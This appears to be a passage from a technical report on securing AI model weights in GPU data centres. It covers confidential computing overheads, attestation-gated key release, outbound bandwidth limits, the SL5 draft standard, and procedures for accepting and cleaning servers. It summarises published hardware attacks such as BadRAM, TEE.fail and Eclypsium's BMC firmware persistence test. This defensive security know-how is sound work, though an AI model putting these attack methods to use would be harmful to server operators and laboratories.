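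### GPU memory and the links between GPUs

Once the weights are in the GPU, access control protects them. The GPU blocks the host from accessing its protected region. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are stored there as plaintext because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow.

Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 adds memory encryption, but its researchers had no B100 to test. NVIDIA's white paper lists encrypted links between GPUs as new in Blackwell, but not memory encryption. It refers once to keys that encrypt and decrypt GPU memory, without explaining what they cover. Operators should assume that the memory is unencrypted until NVIDIA clearly documents otherwise. A BMC implant still can't read unencrypted GPU memory unless the access control fails, and a physical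 attacker would have to probe memory inside the GPU's package.

| Generation | Processor to GPU | GPU memory | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted | Access control | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell | Encrypted | Access control; encryption unconfirmed | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |

For the newer Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the same protection across a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

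These protections don't automatically cover traffic between servers, which is a serious limit for large training runs. Network cards are outside the trusted set, so software in the virtual machine has to encrypt whatever it sends through them.

### Measured overheads

*Confidential LLM Inference* measured a 4% to 8% loss in inference speed on H100s, and the loss shrank as the GPU processed more requests at once. The slowdown was far greater in training, where Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that protecting the traffic between four GPUs made each step take about eight times as long on average (*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*).

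Blackwell's encrypted links have changed this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on one eight-GPU B200 server with protection on and off.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
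| Inference on one GPU, standard software with unsuitable settings | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The GPU's arithmetic is as fast as before, so the slowdown comes from communication. Each task the processor submits to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that submitted about 181 tasks for each step, protection made the step 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the tasks into one submission, the step took only 4% longer. Most of the 35% to 39% overhead is therefore avoidable, while the training overhead comes entirely from encrypted traffic between GPUs.

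Encrypted loading is fast enough for large models. Each GPU received about 10 gigabytes a second, so a one-terabyte model spread over eight GPUs would load in about 13 seconds if storage could supply the data that fast.

NVIDIA also reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so operators should repeat the test with their own model. They should restart the server between runs, because one of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed an overhead of 16% when the real figure was 2%. Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up, attestation or traffic between servers.

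Confidential mode has other drawbacks. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, some programming features don't work in it, and some versions of the virtualisation software QEMU need twice as much host memory as the virtual machines use. The GPU also disables its performance counters, which engineers use to find slow code. A development mode turns them back on, but an operator shouldn't use it with valuable weights.

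### Releasing keys only after attestation

Encrypting stored weights protects them from a malicious drive or DPU, and from a thief with a copy of the checkpoint. The server still needs the key to load the model, and if the key is on the server's own disk, an implant that controls the host can read it. A separate key service should therefore hold the key and release it only to a server that passes attestation.

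1. The confidential virtual machine starts and creates a temporary key pair. The private half never leaves its protected memory.
2. It sends the key service the public half, tied to attestation reports for the processor, the virtual machine's software and the GPUs.
3. The service checks the reports against its list of approved firmware, software and machines.
4. It encrypts the storage key with the public half, so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it.
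5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs.

This procedure stops a server with altered firmware from getting the storage key. Without confidential computing, however, the weights are afterwards in ordinary memory, where an implant that enters the server later can read both them and the key.

If the key service fails, no server can reload its model after a restart. Healthy servers will also not get keys if someone updates their firmware without adding the new measurements to the approved list. Under pressure to restore service, an administrator may be tempted to add an exception that skips attestation. It is safer to test each update on a few servers first and require two people to approve any exception.

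Approving too much software is another common failure. If the approved virtual machine includes a remote command line, anyone who can log in can copy the weights once the server has the key. Revoking the key then doesn't help, because the server has already used it to decrypt the weights.

### BadRAM

Two attacks on processors show how confidential computing can fail. The first, BadRAM, appeared in December 2024, and Gu and colleagues cite it among the flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues describe it in *BadRAM: Practical Memory Aliasing Attacks on Trusted Execution Environments*.

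Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's capacity to the server. The researchers altered this chip so that it reported twice the real capacity. The processor then had two addresses for the same physical location. It protected only one of them, so an attacker who controlled the host could use the other to overwrite the virtual machine's encrypted memory. This let the attacker restore old data and make an altered virtual machine pass attestation.

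The equipment cost about $10. The attacker usually needed brief physical access to the module as well as control of the host. But some modules left the small chip unlocked, so software with administrator rights could alter it.

Many BMCs can reach the same chips. Moore found a general command for this internal bus in firmware from 17 of 19 vendors, and on HPE's iLO 4 and iLO 5 an ordinary user account could make lasting changes to a module's identity data. A BMC implant might therefore make the physical step unnecessary on servers with unlocked modules, though no one has publicly demonstrated this.

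AMD released firmware that checks for duplicate memory addresses at start-up, and its attestation reports can now show that the check succeeded. A key service should require a report that shows this. AMD also recommended memory modules that lock the chip. Intel's TDX already had protection against duplicate addresses.

### TEE.fail

TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, requires much more access. The attacker must control the host's operating system and put a device between a DDR5 memory module and the motherboard to record the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

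Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Researchers could work out a signing key by watching which ciphertexts repeated during a signature. They recovered Intel attestation keys from a fully updated server, which let them forge reports that made an unprotected virtual machine look protected, including one that used an NVIDIA GPU.

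A BMC implant can't install such a device. But an attacker could extract a key from a server they own, then use it to forge reports for a different machine. To refuse these forgeries, a key service has to accept reports only from the operator's own processors and GPUs. Even this check fails if the attacker has had physical access to one of them.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk, but its white paper lists protection from devices inserted on the DDR memory bus among the goals of GPU confidential computing. Operators should therefore treat confidential computing as strong protection against a remote attacker or a BMC implant, but not against a technician who can open the server.

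### Limits on outbound data

If every other barrier fails, an outbound limit can still make a large theft too slow. The operator chooses the shortest time in which an attacker could be allowed to copy the model:

limit in bytes per second = model size in bytes / shortest acceptable time in seconds

If stealing a one-terabyte model is to take at least a year, the limit on outbound data is about 32,000 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, all legitimate users together would share about 8,000 tokens a second. One busy eight-GPU server can produce that much, so the limit would be far too strict for a public chatbot but might suit a small group of internal users.

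Text compresses far better than weights, so a gateway that compresses all output lets legitimate users send more data within the limit without helping a thief much.

Separate hardware has to enforce the limit on outbound traffic, because an implant in a DPU or BMC could ignore a limit enforced by that device's own firmware. The limit should cover the combined traffic of all servers that hold the model, through every exit, including the management network. Outbound limits often fail because someone adds a fast connection for backups or monitoring and forgets to restrict it.

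A limit on outbound data does little to protect keys, small fine-tuning add-ons or research ideas. RAND notes that research ideas can leak through low-bandwidth channels, such as a conversation or a visible screen.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these barriers in a design meant to resist the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI laboratories, data-centre companies and government specialists, published version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026. The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

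The most valuable models would run only in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave must be in a single building and run only tested, signed software. Hardware limits the enclave's outbound traffic, and anything larger must leave on encrypted physical media. The draft gives no figure for the limit, and it states that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need.

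The draft also requires AI accelerators, such as GPUs, to protect themselves from a compromised host.

| Requirement for accelerators | Gap in current hardware, according to the draft |
|---|---|
| The accelerator itself blocks the host from its memory | NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the processor's protection |
| It runs only signed code, including the programs that do the model's arithmetic | Blackwell relies on the processor here too |
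| It prevents approved operations from leaking data in combination | Current products have no mechanism for this |
| It resists physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted | Commercial products exclude physical attacks |
| It encrypts links to other accelerators | None named |
| It proves its identity and firmware before anyone sends it data | None named |

BadRAM and TEE.fail exploit the first gap. If the processor's protection fails, a Blackwell GPU can't protect the weights on its own. An accelerator that controlled its own memory access and received data encrypted from the source would not need to trust the processor. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that works this way.

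The third requirement addresses a less obvious attack, in which a compromised host might run approved programs in an unusual order so that one copies weights into an area from which another sends normal results. The accelerator could refuse to run programs in an unapproved order, or the operator could merge the programs into one and verify it. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training and research, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

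### The cost to research speed

The simpler barriers, such as an isolated management network, closed host channels and dedicated ports, hardly affect researchers and mostly add work for the people who run the servers. Confidential computing slows inference on Blackwell by a few percent, which seems reasonable to protect a model that took months to train. Protected training is harder to justify because, at the measured overhead, a 90-day run would take roughly 9 to 12 days longer, before counting encryption between servers.

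SL5 would change daily work much more. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, would probably suffer most because it needs direct access to the weights and often depends on quick experiments. Training across several sites might become impractical because the enclaves could exchange large amounts of data only on physical media.

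In the talk *Security*, given before the draft, Thiergart (2025) acknowledged that the extreme compartmentalisation of US secret programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. To reduce this loss of productivity, the draft keeps most experiments outside the enclaves, in a wider network with looser rules for code. That network is still cut off from the internet, and everything that enters it has to pass screening.

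The argument for accepting such drawbacks is strongest for models that can do AI research, the draft's main use case. A thief would gain both the current model and a way to make further progress, and a saboteur could set a competitor back at a critical time. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a US policy proposal, adds that AI will increasingly help weaker attackers. But a laboratory may lose more than it saves if it slows its research for years to protect a model that competitors soon match.

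Accelerator makers have to design these protections years before a chip is available, and nobody can add them afterwards. A laboratory could ask for them in its next hardware contracts and build suitable facilities now, but apply the strictest rules only when it has a model that justifies them. This would avoid slowing researchers down in the meantime, but current models would have only the protection that existing hardware provides.

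## Accepting, cleaning and returning servers to service

Current GPU servers lack many of the protections in the SL5 draft, so their operators have to judge for themselves whether the firmware is trustworthy. They need to do this when a server arrives, when it passes from one customer to another, and when there are signs that an attacker has compromised it.

### Checks on delivery

A new server holds no weights, data or keys, so it is easiest to reject at delivery. The operator also records baseline values then for later checks.

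Some of the work comes before the purchase. A former chief security officer of Microsoft's Cloud and AI Security group, writing for IOActive (2023), recalled that Microsoft bought and deployed devices only after the devices and their firmware had passed a security assessment. Few buyers can afford to run such assessments themselves, but they can ask the manufacturer for an independent audit and signed reference values.

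When the servers arrive, the operator should:

1. Compare the serial numbers and device certificates with the supplier's records. Supermicro advertises remote attestation for this purpose.
2. Connect the BMCs only to an isolated network and change every factory password. The DPUs need this too. NVIDIA's installation procedure for BlueField cards includes changing the default password, upgrading the firmware and checking the versions.
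3. Install approved firmware on every component, even if it already reports the right version.
4. Attest the components from a separate verifier and record which certificates belong to which server.
5. Make sure that the identity chip on each memory module, which BadRAM exploited, is locked. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, notes that suppliers have been unreliable about delivering locked modules and prefers that the server lock them itself at start-up.
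6. Read the BMC and UEFI flash externally on a random sample of servers.

An operator can choose the sample size with the formula given earlier for random rechecks of a model's answers. Suppose 10 servers in a shipment of 500 have an implant. Reading 50 servers at random would miss all 10 about 35% of the time, and the operator would have to read about 130 to reduce this to 5%. If the supplier had altered only one server, reading 50 would miss it 90% of the time. Sampling therefore works much better against implants spread across a batch than against one server prepared for a particular target. An operator can make targeting harder by not telling suppliers which servers will hold valuable models.

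### Eclypsium's experiment on IBM's cloud

In February 2019, Eclypsium published an experiment on what happens to firmware when a rented server changes hands, and named the weakness it found Cloudborne. The researchers rented a bare-metal server from SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM had bought in 2013. They knew SoftLayer used some Supermicro hardware with vulnerable firmware, and they chose a data centre that seemed to have few machines of one type so that it would be easier to rent the same one again.

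The server's BMC had the latest firmware listed on Supermicro's site. The researchers noted the serial numbers, copied the BMC's firmware image and changed one bit in a comment in one of its text files. The change didn't affect how the BMC worked, but it would show whether anyone had replaced the image. They installed the altered image, added a BMC account with administrator rights and returned the server to IBM. They then kept requesting rentals until they got the same machine again, which they confirmed by its serial number.

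| What the researchers checked | After the server's return |
|---|---|
| The extra administrator account | Removed |
| The altered BMC firmware | Still there |
| The BMC's logs | Still there |
| The BMC's root password | Unchanged |

IBM's process had removed the account but had not changed the firmware. A new customer could read the old logs to see what the previous one had done, and anyone who had learned the root password could use it again. The experiment didn't include a working implant, but the BMC had accepted an image that Supermicro did not make, so it would probably have accepted malicious code too.

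Eclypsium first reported the problem to IBM on 6 September 2018. IBM acknowledged the report four days later, but Eclypsium still saw no sign of a fix on 16 February 2019. On 25 February, the day before Eclypsium published, IBM announced a new policy, quoted in The Register (2019). Before giving a server to another customer, IBM would rewrite its BMC with factory firmware, even if the BMC already reported the latest version. It would also erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords. IBM said it had found no indication that anyone had exploited the weakness maliciously.

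Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium still had unauthorised access to a server on the morning of 26 February. This could still be consistent with IBM's account, because the new policy applied when a server moved to its next customer, so it would not yet have covered a server still on lease.

IBM rated the problem's severity "low". According to SC Media, IBM argued that a BMC's limited processing power and memory made such attacks difficult, and that each customer's BMCs were on a private network, separate from other customers' BMCs and from unassigned machines. Eclypsium rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, because a BMC can control the host, access its memory and send data out.

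IBM's argument about processing power is weak, since an implant needs very little of it to change how the host boots. The separate networks are a better defence because they make it harder for a former customer to contact an implant, but they don't stop the implant from attacking the host. The score from Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, is somewhat too high because it assumes that the attacker needs no privileges. If the administrator rights that come with a bare-metal server count as a high privilege, the same formula gives 8.2, which is still "high". These scores measure how bad an attack could be and don't account for how likely it is.

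### What bare-metal and GPU clouds do now

IBM's 2019 policy covers the main gaps that Eclypsium found, but if the BMC's own software rewrites the firmware, an implant like iLOBleed could fake the result. Erasing the logs protects the previous customer's privacy but also destroys evidence, so the provider should first copy them to a separate server with restricted access.

Eclypsium said the weakness was common to many providers, though its published test covered only SoftLayer. There is no public count of GPU clouds that rewrite BMC, UEFI and DPU firmware between customers. The SemiAnalysis audit found that some machines went to new customers without even a fresh operating system, which suggests that providers' practices vary widely.

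Providers also need to know which firmware version to install. Nanos and colleagues recommend joining NVIDIA's embargo programme, whose members learn of flaws before the public does. A member could have patched firmware ready for its cleaning process on the day of disclosure. Together was the only GPU cloud they knew of that paid outsiders for reporting flaws.

A provider can test its return process by leaving harmless markers on a spare server. Staff could add a BMC account, change an unimportant BMC setting, install an older signed firmware version and leave a file on each DPU. Any marker that remains after the server goes through the normal process shows what the process missed. The test should include a component that rejects the older firmware, and staff should record the rejection.

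### What each cleaning step removes

The table assumes that the step succeeds and that nothing reinfects the component afterwards. "GPU board" covers the GPUs and the board's management controller.

| Cleaning step | Host's disks | UEFI flash | BMC firmware | BMC settings | DPUs | Drive firmware | GPU board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the host's operating system | Yes, if it wipes every drive and boot partition | No | No | No | No | No | No |
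| Replace all disks | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Update the BMC through its own software | No | No | Unreliable | Usually no | No | No | No |
| Rewrite UEFI through the BMC | No | Only if the BMC is clean | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reinstall the DPUs' operating systems | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Rewrite the BMC and UEFI chips externally | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers the whole chip | No | No | No |
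| Replace the motherboard and BMC module | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Replace the GPU board | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The entry for DPUs is "partly" because each card also has its own firmware and BMC, which need to be rewritten separately. ConnectX cards are not in the table, but they also need to be replaced or have their firmware rewritten.

An external rewrite must include any spare flash chip. The rewrite also erases serial numbers, network addresses and other machine-specific data. The technician should restore these from the inventory or the manufacturer's records, because data copied from the suspect chip could bring the implant back. A replacement board needs the same checks as a new delivery.

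### The order of cleaning

A cleaning step is only as trustworthy as the component that performs it. On Supermicro's servers, all firmware updates for the BMC, UEFI and the board's programmable logic go through the BMC, so an implant in the BMC could fake or alter any of these updates.

A compromised BMC can also affect other controllers. CVE-2024-0114, a flaw in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper boards, let an attacker with administrator access to the BMC gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller, according to a UAE Cyber Security Council alert published by the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM. Version 1.6.0 of the board's firmware fixed it. CISA and the NSA warned, according to SecurityWeek, that attackers with access to a BMC could spread implants that TPM attestation would not detect. A server may therefore have a compromised BMC even if its host passes TPM attestation.

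The host can infect the BMC as well. If the operator cleans the BMC while malware is still running on the host, the malware may reinfect it through an internal channel. If the operator cleans only the host, the BMC may reinfect the host. This order avoids both problems:

1. Cut mains power and remove all the drives.
2. Rewrite the BMC's flash externally, or replace the module that carries the BMC.
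3. Start the BMC on an isolated network with the host off. Set a new password, close the channels from the host and attest the BMC from another machine. On the DGX H100 and H200, NVIDIA's BMC firmware can limit the host's IPMI commands or hide the channel completely.
4. Use the clean BMC to rewrite UEFI and the programmable logic, unless the technician has already done so externally.
5. Start the host from a temporary operating system that contains no keys, with the IOMMU on. Rewrite the firmware of the GPU board, DPUs and network cards, and attest each one. Replace any card that fails.
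6. Install new or verified drives, then the permanent operating system.
7. Give the server new keys only after it passes a final attestation.

The operator cleans the DPUs and network cards before installing the permanent operating system because the installation files may pass through them. Some implants in these cards might still attack the temporary system, so it should contain nothing valuable and the operator should discard it afterwards.

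Automatic recovery can help, but it shouldn't replace this procedure. Supermicro keeps two backup images for the BMC, UEFI and programmable logic, and its root of trust can restore a corrupt image when the server starts. But it does so only if it detects the corruption, and on the X13SEM-F it would not have detected Binarly's altered kernel. The Open Compute Project's *The Latest on OCP Security Project Updates* defines recovery as restoring "critical data" as well as code, so a product that restores only the firmware image meets only part of that definition.

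### A returned server with an unexplained mismatch

Suppose a GPU cloud provider takes back an eight-GPU server on 10 June. The BMC reports the approved firmware version, but the firmware's measurement doesn't match the vendor's reference value, and nobody has recorded an update. The measurement last matched on 1 March. One customer used the server until 20 April, and another used it from then until its return.

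The provider first removes the server from the automatic reinstallation queue, because reinstallation would restart the machine and overwrite evidence. It then isolates the server at the switch and preserves the evidence as described earlier, ending with an external copy of the flash.

Staff then look for an innocent cause, such as an interrupted update or a reference file missing from the verifier. If the flash contains a genuine version and the maintenance records explain how it got there, the server can go through normal cleaning. If the program code doesn't match any released version, or nobody can explain the mismatch, the provider should treat the server as compromised since 1 March. It can't assume that the second customer was responsible, because someone on its own staff might have made the change.

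The provider should also check other BMCs that share this server's network or BMC password, and any other servers that the two customers rented. NIST's *SP 800-223*, a guide to securing high-performance computing, warns that full control of one compute node may amount to full control of every system in the cluster, depending on the configuration.

It then cleans the server in the order above. It also uses a different machine to replace keys, and only after isolating the server, because an implant could read the new keys too.

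| Key or credential | Who replaces it | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| BMC passwords and keys | Provider | Include every controller that shares them |
| Administrators' passwords typed into the BMC | Provider | Check where else administrators used them |
| Keys that control the cluster's network | Provider | Replace them across the whole network |
| Storage credentials | Whoever runs the storage | Search the logs for downloads by unfamiliar machines |
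| Disk and checkpoint encryption keys | Provider or customer | Encrypt the data again with the new key |
| Login keys, tokens and certificates on the host | Customer | Revoke the old ones |
| Attestation certificates of replaced parts | Provider | Remove them from the approved list |

Replacing an encryption key doesn't protect a file the attacker has already copied. If the old key could decrypt a model's weights, the customer has to look for evidence of a download and may have to assume the model was stolen.

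Both customers also need to recheck their checkpoints, so the provider has to tell them promptly and give them the dates. How many checkpoints they have to check depends on what the server could change:

- If it ran a finished model with read-only access to storage, the stored checkpoints are probably intact. The customer should confirm this in the storage logs and review important answers that the server produced.
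- If it had mounted a shared file system, the customer should check every checkpoint there, including those that the server never opened. NIST explains that the operating system on each node usually enforces access to such file systems, so a rogue node can control all the data.
- If it took part in a training run, every later checkpoint is suspect, because its gradients affected every copy of the model.

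For the first two cases, the customer can compare each file with a hash that another machine computed before 1 March, or before the file reached the shared storage. Hashes don't help with the third case. The safest remedy is to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the server's last good measurement, or before it joined the run if that was later, but this could waste months of computing. Repeating a random sample of training steps on clean machines and testing the model's behaviour takes less computing but is less reliable.

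The provider can return the server to service once it has rewritten or replaced every suspect component, and each of those that supports attestation has passed an external check. It would be sensible to run low-value work on it for a few weeks and record the BMC's traffic at the switch. If the same mismatch returns, something is still reinfecting the BMC, and the provider should retire the server.

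Drives whose firmware nobody can verify should not go back into service, and destroying them is safer than erasing them. The decision is hardest for the GPU board because it is valuable. Keeping the board is reasonable for most uses if its controller and GPUs have fixed firmware and pass attestation, but a laboratory that fears a state attacker may prefer to replace it. The provider shouldn't resell suspect parts, because that would pass the problem to another buyer. It should keep the altered chip as evidence.

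### What NIST's guides say

No current NIST guide requires private GPU clouds to rewrite firmware between customers. *SP 800-223*, final since February 2024, comes closest. It recommends cleaning compute nodes between jobs, for example by resetting GPUs, rebooting, and "validating and checking firmware". NIST calls this cleaning "highly recommended" but says operators must balance it against keeping the machines busy. The guide doesn't explain how to check the firmware, and it focuses mainly on data left behind by the previous job. An accompanying set of security controls by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) became final in May.

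The newer *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) applies this work to AI data centres and ranks firmware threats among the most significant these centres face. It points out that renting a bare-metal server can give an attacker the access needed to attack UEFI. It discusses hardware roots of trust and confidential computing as remedies, but gives no procedure for accepting a server, cleaning it or returning it to service. It leaves the supply chain to a related project.

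NIST published *SP 800-239* as an initial public draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September, so its text may still change. It is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein expects it to have more influence than that suggests. The firm's client note, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says that earlier NIST publications became requirements for government contractors and that this one could too.

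### What the Open Compute Project asks of manufacturers

The Open Compute Project has two programmes for hardware makers. Under S.A.F.E., outside reviewers examine a product's firmware. The project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the process, which reached version 1.1 in October 2024. S.O.L.I.D. lists the security features a product should have, and its version 1.0 dates from 27 January 2026.

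*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes three cumulative scopes for a S.A.F.E. review. The first covers flaws that could compromise one component, the second adds interactions between components, and the third adds resistance to physical attack. The reviewer tests the manufacturer's fixes and can then write a short report, which the manufacturer decides whether to publish. The review has no pass mark, and the report may list problems that remain unfixed.

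IOActive's *Open Compute Project Security Appraisal Framework Evaluation* advertises help with S.A.F.E. "certification", a word that could mislead buyers. They should read the product's S.A.F.E. report, check which scopes it covers and confirm that it applies to the firmware version they will install, because each new version needs a follow-up review. Even a good report describes only the product's design and code, so it doesn't show that a particular server arrived without an implant.

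S.O.L.I.D. is more specific. Among other things, it requires manufacturers to:

- sign firmware, and have the product verify the signature before installing or running it;
- block older versions and prevent any firmware changes after start-up finishes;
- measure the configuration as well as the code;
- provide a way to restore each piece of firmware remotely;
- provide a way to erase all user data between uses, and all secrets when the product is retired.

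A correct signature check would have stopped Eclypsium's altered image, and the ban on changes after start-up would also have stopped a customer from altering firmware through the host's operating system. But the erasure requirement covers user data, not firmware, and although manufacturers must offer the function, cloud providers don't have to use it. A PCIe device may also keep its "persistent configuration" when it resets, and an implant could hide there.

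Hummel describes the requirements as practical guidance rather than definite specifications, and not all of them apply to every product. If a product lacks a required feature, the reviewer records whether the product is still secure, according to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes a company's review service.

Both programmes are voluntary unless a buyer writes them into a contract. For a laboratory that rents servers, the contract with the cloud provider matters more than the manufacturer's compliance. That contract should require the provider to rewrite the BMC, UEFI and DPU firmware before each lease, state which component performs each rewrite, and give the laboratory a fresh attestation report for every server. It should also require the provider to notify the laboratory if a server it has used fails a later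 firmware check, because the laboratory would not otherwise know to re-examine its checkpoints.
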